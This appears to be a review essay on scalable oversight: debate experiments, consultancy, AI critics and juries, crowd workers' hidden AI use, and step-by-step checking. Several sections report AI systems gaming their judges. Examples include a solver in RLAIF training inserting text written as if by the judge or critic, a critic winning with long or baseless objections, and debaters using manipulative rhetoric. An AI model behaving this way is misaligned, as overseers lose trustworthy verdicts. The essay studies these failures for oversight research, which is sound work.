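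Human judges are less reliable than *H*, so the proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited by the debaters' ability rather than the judge's, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold. If one person falls short, they suggest that taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges or giving better judges more weight may improve the results.

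Voting helps only if most judges are right about the debate they are judging, so a lie that still fools most people after a rebuttal would also fool a large jury.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but saw the arguments and short quotations marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time.

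The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The consultants argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and judges were right 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent the worst case of RLHF, where a knowledgeable system says what sounds true and nobody contradicts it.

More skilful debaters seemed to help judges in debate but harm their judgment in consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, the two methods gave similar results. Khan and colleagues (2024) later found that AI debaters could help human judges, again with a text that only the debaters could see, and that stronger consultants made judges less accurate. If that pattern holds, one-sided advice becomes more dangerous as AI systems improve, while debate may become more useful.

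These experiments hide the story from the judge, who can learn a decisive fact from one genuine quotation. Many real checks are harder because someone checking a strong system's proof or legal analysis may have every page and still not understand it.

### Debates for judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no hidden text. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken. The 507 human judges came from Prolific and answered questions on ten topics that few people know well, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules.

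Each judge first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded some research and gave up. Debaters argued over the two specific statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words each per round, and most judges then answered the same question again. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other insisted that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

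About half of the judges came to the study already holding the false general belief. People were fairly evenly split, and where they weren't, the researchers removed members of the larger group at random. This let the researchers test whether debate corrects false beliefs more often than it creates them.

| What judges did | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
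| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

(These published group sizes add up to 493, slightly fewer than 507.)

In the first group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. With consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger rise than debate produced, without improving accuracy.

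The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is unlikely to be chance, but with only 92 people, the final score isn't reliably better than a coin toss. The last two groups in the table also read a debate alone first, so they can be used to check the result. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. After reading the debate, 58 people changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 did the reverse. The benefit therefore looks real, but it is probably closer to ten percentage points than sixteen.

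Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but chance could easily explain the rise from 50.6% to 58.4%.

In the first group, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among judges who started with the false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who started with the true one. If those rates held on every question, a majority vote of a large crowd would fail without debate whenever more than about 28% of the crowd started with the false belief. After a debate, it would fail only if more than about 78% started with it. That would be a great improvement, but each rate comes from fewer than 50 people, and real questions vary in difficulty.

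### What voting and discussion added

The researchers formed the experiment's 72 juries from individual answers they had already collected. Each jury combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate but never voted together. The researchers then calculated each jury's majority verdict before and after the debate, both with equal votes and with votes weighted by the judges' confidence.

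| Groups of three | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| All 72, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| All 72, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| 36 with mostly well-informed members, majority vote | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 36 with mostly misinformed members, majority vote | 19.4% | 41.7% |

The rise of nearly 20 points mostly reflects the effect of the debate, because it compares groups that had not read the debate with groups that had. Individual judges who had read a debate were right about 59% to 61% of the time, depending on which of the overlapping samples we use, so combining three votes added one to four points. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more groups than plain voting did, a difference too small to mean much.

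Discussion after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. The 127 people in the fourth row of the first table talked for three to ten minutes in chat rooms with two to four judges and a neutral coordinator. Six changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose again. Among judges who talked with two AI models, each arguing for one side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

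This differs from what seems to happen on r/RealOrAI, where one member can find the original of a photograph and show it to the rest. Carro and colleagues told their judges not to look anything up, and everyone in a room had read the same debate, so the judges could exchange impressions but had little new evidence to offer one another.

The juries were right 65% of the time, but with only 72 groups, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 76%. Suppose it is 65% for both flawed and sound answers, and a company uses such juries to screen 2,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. The juries would catch 65 flawed answers and miss 35. They would also flag 665 sound ones, so only 9% of the flags would be correct. Among the answers they passed, the share with flaws would fall from 5% to 2.8%. This screening would be somewhat useful if a cheap second check could sort through the flags,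 but it would be a poor final safeguard against a dangerous answer.

Verdicts that are right 65% of the time can be more useful for training, because training combines many of them. If the mistakes are random, the model still earns more reward for true answers than for false ones. But the groups with mostly misinformed members were right only 41.7% of the time. On topics where the crowd shares a false belief, training on its verdicts would push the model towards that belief.

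An organisation could keep only the confident verdicts. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after a debate were right 74% of the time, and those at 85 or more were right 75% of the time. But only 28% of judgments reached 85, and someone else would have to decide the rest. Confidence would also be a bad filter after consultancy, which made people surer without making them more accurate.

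These were fairly simple factual questions, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having specialists verify them. The debaters also argued for assigned sides. A system trained to win could look for the falsehoods and ways of arguing that people find most convincing.

### When one debater uses manipulative rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those ways of arguing on 369 people. Each person read one debate between two AI systems about a detective story. One system accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story and learned its facts only from the debate.

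In most of the debates, the researchers regenerated one side's later speeches using a manipulative technique. They made the speeches longer, filled them with professional-sounding jargon, used faulty logic such as false dilemmas, or exploited anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. They manipulated the truthful side's speeches as often as the other side's, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

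Manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The result therefore probably overstates the effect of a random piece of jargon or padding. It's a better guide to what a system might learn in training, because training also keeps whatever works.

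A shift of this size changes a crowd's accuracy much more than a single judge's. Suppose each judge is right 55% of the time in an ordinary debate, and that accuracy drops 8.6 points, to 46.4%, when only the dishonest side uses manipulation. If the judges are independent and the debates equally hard, Condorcet's formula gives these results.

| Number of judges | Majority right, no manipulation | Majority right, manipulation by the dishonest side |
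|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 46% |
| 3 | 57% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 40% |
| 101 | 84% | 23% |

With 101 judges, a drop of 8.6 points in each person's accuracy lowers the majority's accuracy by about 61 points. The result depends heavily on the size of the drop. A drop of 2.9 points would leave the majority right 66% of the time, and one of 14.2 points would leave it right 3% of the time. The starting accuracy of 55% is also an assumption. Judges who are right 80% of the time could lose 8.6 points and still form an excellent crowd, so the danger is greatest on difficult questions, where people barely beat chance.

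The same techniques would help an honest debater, and might cancel out if both sides used them equally well. But the judges would then have to tell which side was truthful, and there is little sign that they were good at this. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, because they chose the first speaker almost as often when that speaker was wrong (59%) as when that speaker was right (63%).

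That looks like a preference for whoever speaks first. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept each story's speaking order the same in every version. The truth came first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first pair may have been easier to solve. Running each debate in both orders would separate these explanations, and it would keep a preference for the first speaker from pushing a whole crowd toward the same side.

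When the researchers asked afterwards which side had used manipulation, only 30% of participants identified it correctly. Those participants had chosen the manipulative side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking every judge to name the physical evidence for each accusation might therefore help, though people who already focus on it may just be more careful readers.

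### Can people do better by asking questions or doing research?

A judge could question the system whose answer is in doubt, which is simpler than setting up a debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people recruited through Prolific. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to an older OpenAI model, and they knew it was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked the model directly, it got three of each person's four questions right.

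People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's direct answer was wrong, and in about 82% of the cases where it was right.

Adding voters would make the group worse at catching the model's errors. If every wrong answer were equally hard to detect, a majority of 11 such people would reject a wrong answer 19% of the time, compared with 38% for one person. As the crowd grew, it would side with the model on nearly everything and catch almost none of its errors, even though the crowd's overall accuracy would rise above a single person's and approach the model's own 75%.

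Even the 38% partly reflects luck. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Recchia and colleagues warn that this kind of questioning may stop working on models that stay consistent when they are wrong.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no reliable overall benefit. The group that read the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it fits the idea that an opposing argument helps most when the first answer is false.

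A second experiment gave people much more time. It recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online, or roughly 16 hours per person in total. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

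People with the list of questions GPT-4 suggested were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. A separate group of ten people who researched without any AI help also scored 73%. Outside experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list may have led people to spend time on many unhelpful questions.

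People also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who verifies those may trust the conclusion too. Trusting the model was reasonable, since it was right three times in four, but a crowd whose members have all seen its answer first will tend to share its mistakes.

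### Critiques and panels with AI judges

A critique is simpler than a debate and more direct than a list of research questions because it points to a specific fault that a reader can check, such as a wrong number in a translation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The AI critics also invented problems.

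As the quality of answers rises, a critic's false objections matter more, and the critic helps only if people can check what it says. Suppose a critic finds 90% of the real flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of sound answers. If 200 answers in 1,000 are flawed, it raises 180 real objections and 80 false ones. If only 20 are flawed, it raises 18 real objections and 98 false ones. People who accept every objection would then be wrong about most of them, and people who have learned to ignore objections would miss the real ones.

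Elasky and colleagues found the same requirement in experiments with AI judges. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. The judge accepted fewer wrong solutions while rejecting hardly any more right ones.

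In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement without checking the reasons for it. Five pairings are too few to show a general rule. But one critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so an organisation might get much of the value of debate with less reading.

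With human judges and a very capable critic, the first of those two problems might disappear, but the second might get worse. The critic could know far more than its readers, who would then be less able to check its objections and more tempted to accept them on trust.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges on their debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading a debate, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance. The larger models already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

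The researchers tested panels of AI judges, each instructed to hold a true or false general belief. In half of the panels, judges with the false belief outnumbered the others by one. When the panel grew from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 56.3% with majority voting and from 55.3% to 62.1% with confidence weighting. Neither increase was statistically significant.

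With this design, a result near 50% was likely at any panel size. In one set of three-judge panels, judges given the true belief were right 97% of the time after the debate, compared with 4% for judges given the false belief. Most verdicts followed the belief the researchers had given the majority. This clearly shows that a shared error can survive a vote, but it is little evidence about panels whose members usually start out right.

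Having three copies of a model discuss the question until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on seven-judge panels that combined different models and personas. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so it's unclear which made discussion useful.

### Training models on debate verdicts

The debaters in all of these experiments stayed the same, but a system trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to fool that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied whether an opponent can prevent this. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF except that an AI judge provides the ratings.

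The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, a second copy of the trained model first wrote a critique. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

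In ordinary training, the solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to add comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Asking the judge eight times didn't prevent this, because all eight verdicts came from the same model and shared its weaknesses.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be correct. Keeping the gains matters more than the two-point improvement, because when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when a model has peaked and so can't stop training there.

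The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but could also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic eventually almost never admitted that a solution was correct, although some versions of its prompt included an instruction to do so. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

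Similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less encouraging. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model at the start, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning artificially.

Neither team used human judges, who might be harder to fool with text made to look as if the judge wrote it, but easier to fool in other ways. Length may sway both human and AI judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, longer speeches had the largest estimated effect of the four techniques on human verdicts, at 11.1 points, although the plausible range just includes zero.

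## What changes when the judges use AI or are AI?

The experiments with AI critics and debaters used AI openly, but paid workers can also ask a chatbot for help without telling anyone. Majority voting treats each vote as a separate judgment, so if many workers consult the same model, their votes may reflect far fewer separate judgments.

### How many crowd workers use AI

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Communications of the ACM) gives an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI. In 2023, the researchers paid 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts and gave them no instructions about AI. A classifier, trained on summaries that people wrote before chatbots existed and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4, labelled about a third of the new ones AI-written. The estimate is more believable because the classifier had no data on copying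 and pasting, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had pasted text and only 9% of the rest.

In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the researchers tried to discourage AI use. Forbidding it and showing the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy the text, cut the estimated share of workers using AI from 27.6% to 15.9%. Politely asking people to use their own words made almost no difference. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who showed the strictest signs of it admitted it.

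The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones (40% versus 31%), but they were much more similar to one another. Using AI therefore helps someone who wants one good summary but hurts someone who wants many separate opinions.

More recent evidence is limited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, raters suspected AI use in 17.9% of survey answers, but this was a different kind of task, so we can't tell whether AI use has gone up or down. Both figures also concern writing, and none of these studies measured how often workers use AI to choose between "real" and "fake". Workers may be less tempted to use AI for this, since choosing a label is less work than writing a summary. But a label gives a classifier no text to examine, so an organiser would have more trouble detecting AI use.

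### How private advice becomes a shared error

Suppose a third of a large crowd privately asks the same model about each item and copies its answer. The model is right 90% of the time. The other two thirds judge for themselves, and on easy items 70% of them are right.

When the model is wrong about an easy item, a third of the crowd is wrong with it. Of the remaining two thirds, 70% are right, but they make up only 47% of the whole crowd, so the majority is wrong. Without the model, the majority of a large enough crowd would have got every easy item right.

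| Items | One worker, no AI | One worker, on average, if a third copy the model | Large-crowd limit, no AI | Large-crowd limit if a third copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 77% | 100% | 90% |
| Hard | 30% | 50% | 0% | 90% |

On easy items, the average worker becomes more accurate but the crowd becomes less accurate. On hard items, both improve, and the crowd improves greatly. In both cases the crowd ends up exactly as accurate as the model, so the organiser is paying for answers the model could have given alone. The danger is greatest when workers check answers from the same model they consult, or from a similar one, because the model they consult may well repeat the mistake they are supposed to catch.

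Private voting can't prevent this. The workers need never meet, and each may sincerely believe that they have added an independent opinion.

Consulting different models might help if they make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like one noisy oracle.

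That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, whatever their reasoning. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation of 0.77 shows that averaging the three models would remove little of their error, but it is weak evidence that they share the same biases.

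Spiro also tested whether AI errors had already spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the community's forecasts before and after the launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, he found no significant shift towards the models. For every ten percentage points between the community and the models, the community moved about 0.2 points towards the models, with a plausible range from −0.3 to 0.7.

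This null result is very weak evidence about crowds today. The "after" forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, only two months after the launch, and the models whose influence Spiro measured did not exist yet. Spiro calculated that the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models he tested, because they forecast much better than those models. The site combines forecasts by taking their median, which would barely move if a few forecasters copied a model.

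Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, people overestimated the chance of events on largely the same topics as the models later did. He suggests that the models picked up these biases from human writing. With only five topics, the pattern could be a coincidence. But if he is right, asking a model would often confirm a mistake that the crowd already shares.

### Open advice: helpful when right, misleading when wrong

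In their deepfake experiment, Groh and colleagues gave advice openly. After people judged a video, they saw the winning detector's estimate of how likely it was to be fake and could change their answer. The recruits' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, but the detector alone was right on 80% of the same videos. Berger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

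On the 40 videos that the detector got right, seeing its estimate made people's answers about 10% more accurate. On the other ten, where it was wrong or undecided, their answers became about 3% less accurate. The worst case among these was a very blurry deepfake that the detector gave a 28% chance of being fake. People may have deferred to the detector because they could see so little themselves.

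The detector's confident mistakes did more harm. It put the chance that deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin were fake at 2% and 8%, respectively. After participants saw these estimates, correct answers on the Kim video fell from 56% to 34%, so a large crowd's majority vote would have changed from fake to real. On the Putin video, correct answers fell from 70% to 55%, so the majority was still right.

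People probably did better than the detector on these two videos because they could consider whether Kim speaks English or would say such a thing. The detector was trained on swapped faces, whereas these fakes altered the lips. An organiser most needs the crowd's own opinion in cases like this, but showing people the machine's verdict first can keep them from forming one.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

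The simplest remedy is to hide the machine's verdict from the human judges. In the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues tested in 2026, one person and one machine judge an item separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise a second person, also judging independently, decides.

Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *m* the chance that the machine is right. If all the judgments are independent, their formula for the tree's accuracy simplifies to

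*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m*

The first term covers cases where both people are right, or would be if asked. The second covers cases where they would split and the machine sides with the one who is right. The machine can therefore never overrule two people who agree. The average number of people needed is

2 − [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)]

where the part in square brackets is the chance that the first person and the machine agree. With the accuracies from Groh and colleagues' experiment, 66% for a person and 80% for the detector, the formulas give these results.

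| Method | Accuracy | People needed per item |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 66% | 1 |
| Majority of three people, the third only if the first two disagree | 73% | 2.4 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 79% | 1.4 |
| Machine alone | 80% | 0 |

Berger and colleagues applied the tree to recorded answers from six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, world events and criminal rearrest. It beat the three-person majority in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. On deepfakes the gain was 7.9 points. The tree even beat majorities of 15 people, but it never beat the machine alone.

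The case for the tree therefore depends on having a reason to keep people involved, such as a legal duty or a fear that the machine will fail on something new. The tree also makes it easy to adjust the balance between misses and false alarms, because rejecting an item takes one human flag if the operator sets the machine to flag everything and two human flags if the machine flags nothing.

The tree only partly fixes errors that most people share. In the earlier example, a majority of three catches 22% of the flaws that 30% of people can spot. With a machine that catches 80% of these flaws, the tree catches 43%, but the machine alone would catch nearly twice as many.

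### Advice or separate judgments?

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's verdict and then decides. It used more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical images, news headlines and hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so some of its advantage comes from extra labour.

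The comparison looks less favourable to the tree if the main worry is the machine's mistakes. The two methods differ in what happens after the first person and the AI disagree.

| Who was right at first | Final answer right, with AI advice | Final answer right, with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 80% | 47% |

People who receive advice from an AI usually keep their own answer, which hurts when the AI is right and helps when it is wrong. A second person has no first answer to defend, so they side with a correct AI much more often. But people tend to get the same items wrong as the AI, and the second person sides with a wrong AI slightly more than half the time. The AI was right 77% of the time across the ten datasets, so the tree gained more than it lost.

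As the machine improves, the tree's overall accuracy will look better, but the tree will still let through more of the machine's remaining mistakes than advice would. Suppose the AI gives 20 wrong verdicts in 1,000, and the first person gets 12 of those items right. At the rates in the table, about ten of those 12 correct answers would be kept with advice and about six with the tree. An organisation that cares mainly about those 20 items might reasonably prefer advice, or send every disagreement to an expert instead of another ordinary worker.

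The choice of the second person, who acts as tiebreaker, matters a great deal. In five datasets where the same people had judged with and without advice, pairing a poor judge with a strong tiebreaker was 17 points more accurate than giving that judge AI advice. With a weak tiebreaker, the pairing was slightly less accurate than advice. Since most cases never reach the tiebreaker, an organisation could reserve its best judges for that role.

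Adding the AI's explanation to its advice didn't change the results much. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tiebreaker who is guessing adds very little, and people in that study would have done better to follow the AI.

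In both studies, Berger and colleagues built the tree afterwards from answers that people had given alone, so nobody worked in one. Real tiebreakers would know that a person and a machine had already disagreed, which might make them more careful or more inclined to guess which side was the machine's.

Secret AI use would also undermine the method. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, independently of the machine. When the machine is wrong, the tree corrects the mistake if both people are right, which happens 49% of the time. If a third of workers secretly copy the machine, this falls to 22%. The organiser would see more agreement and lower costs, and might conclude that the system was working better.

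### Can a panel of AI models replace the crowd?

AI judges are much cheaper than people, and an organiser can be sure that they haven't seen one another's answers. But judging separately doesn't make their errors independent. Together, the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were worth little more than two independent votes.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 16 small models that can run on a single graphics processor judged whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were right. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time over 64,824 judgments. The researchers then formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges, and the best jury scored 89.61%.

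That gain of 0.06 points is half the standard error, so it may be due to chance. If the three models had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues explain that the top judges share most of their mistakes, and recommend using one strong judge, which costs a third as much.

The result may not carry over to harder checking tasks. The judges saw the correct answer beside the one they were marking, so they mainly had to compare the two. Judges without a reference answer would have more room to make different mistakes from one another, but also to share a false belief. The researchers also admit that their automatic answer key may misread some unusual formatting. If the key is wrong about an item, every good judge appears to make the same mistake, which would make the juries look less useful than they are.

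Forecasting tests judges on questions nobody can answer yet. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold. He scored them by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the simple average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time.

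Douven then trained two programs on 160 earlier questions to weight the models, and they scored 0.241 and 0.264. Most of that improvement could come from making the forecasts less confident, because ignoring the models altogether would have brought the score down to 0.25. The better-scoring program tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's individual accuracy hardly affected its weight. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Hegeman and Trueblood's correction did something similar with people who misread AI faces, and it also required examples with known answers.

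Human traders did much better than the models. On a larger set of 208 questions, the models' average scored 0.266, while the market price in August 2025, around when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132 (lower is better). Traders can look things up and react to one another's bets, whereas Douven told the models not to search. He also cites an earlier study in which a crowd of 12 models did about as well as 925 human forecasters, but those forecasters were tournament volunteers and the study had only 31 questions. The two results are compatible, because a panel of models may match a group of people who each give a quick opinion and still do much worse than people who gather evidence.

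### When a mixed panel gains

People and machines sometimes fail on different items. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, the crowd alone was right about 8 of the 50 videos, the detector alone was right about between 5 and 12, depending on which participants made up the crowd, and both failed on only two. The detector was slightly better on grainy, blurry or dark videos but had trouble with real videos of two people. *Is this real?* reports that a detector beat people on still images of faces, while people beat a different detector on video.

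Human and machine judges differ most when the material is unlike the machine's training data. Mai and colleagues found that speech detectors separated real from fake clips perfectly under familiar conditions. Under unfamiliar conditions, the detectors rated the fake as more suspicious in only about 25% of pairs of one real and one fake clip, which is much worse than guessing. The pooled ratings of human listeners got about 95% of such pairs right. These detectors date from 2023, and the general-purpose models that now recognise AI prose handle unfamiliar text far better. But a crowd can still be a useful backup in case a machine suddenly stops working.

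The confirmation tree has an exact test of whether the errors differ enough. The tree's verdict differs from the machine's only when two people agree with each other and disagree with the machine, so the tree is more accurate than the machine if the people are right in more than half of those cases. By the same reasoning, replacing the third person in a majority vote with a machine helps if the machine is right more often than that person when the first two disagree.

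If the errors are independent, two people who are each right 70% of the time are right 84% of the time when they agree, so they can improve on a machine that is up to 84% accurate. Correlated errors change that limit. In all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, the tree failed to beat the machine because the machine was too accurate or its errors were too similar to people's.

The limit also falls quickly as people get closer to guessing. A detector that is right 97% of the time would drop to 73.5% in a tree with two people who choose at random. Ordinary readers can hardly tell fluent machine-written prose from human writing, so putting them in the tree for that task would remove most of the detector's value. People who can open a source, or recognise that a politician doesn't speak the language in the video, bring evidence that the machine may lack, so their disagreement is worth collecting.

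## Can the checking be divided up and audited?

Some machine outputs are too long or too technical for an ordinary person to judge as a whole. An organiser might solve this by cutting the checking into pieces that non-experts can handle, giving each piece to a different small crowd, and combining the verdicts. The organiser could then test the crowds by slipping in pieces with known flaws.

### Amplification and factored cognition

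Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train AI systems on problems that nobody can judge directly. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Waiting to see which works better could take ten years. But a person can ask several copies of an AI system narrower questions, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly, and then weigh the answers. These questions can be split again in the same way. Developers then train the system to give the answer that the person and the copies reached together, which makes the copies more capable in the next round. The method is called iterated amplification. The broader idea that people can do difficult thinking in small, separate pieces is called factored cognition.

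Amplification works only if a person with several copies of an AI system does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a program instead of people to split them up. The AI system learned to solve all five, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split up real questions.

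Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested the checking part of the idea with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each step went to at least four judges, who did not see the review or the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

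Judges who saw claims without evidence guessed correctly on 20 of 51. With two levels of evidence, the step-by-step method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. That is an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%.

### How errors add up

Suppose an argument has 20 steps and a separate crowd judges each one. If nine independent people judge a step and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. The chance that all 20 verdicts are right is

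0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A sound argument therefore draws at least one false alarm about 33% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would require each crowd to be right 99.7% of the time.

The 33% figure is calculated on the assumption that the crowds' errors are independent. If false alarms cluster in a few badly worded arguments, fewer sound arguments will draw one, and the figure could be as low as 2%. If no argument draws more than one false alarm, the figure will be 40%.

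The method is much better at rejecting flawed arguments. If one step is wrong, the crowd checking it notices 98% of the time, and when it doesn't, a false alarm on another step sometimes gets the argument rejected anyway. Out of 1,000 arguments, 50 of them flawed, the crowds would reject about 49 flawed ones and 316 sound ones. A second crowd could recheck every rejected step. If its errors were also independent, requiring both crowds to object would cut false alarms from 33% of sound arguments to under 1%, while misses would rise from about 1% of flawed arguments to 4%. In practice, wording that confused the first crowd would probably confuse the second.

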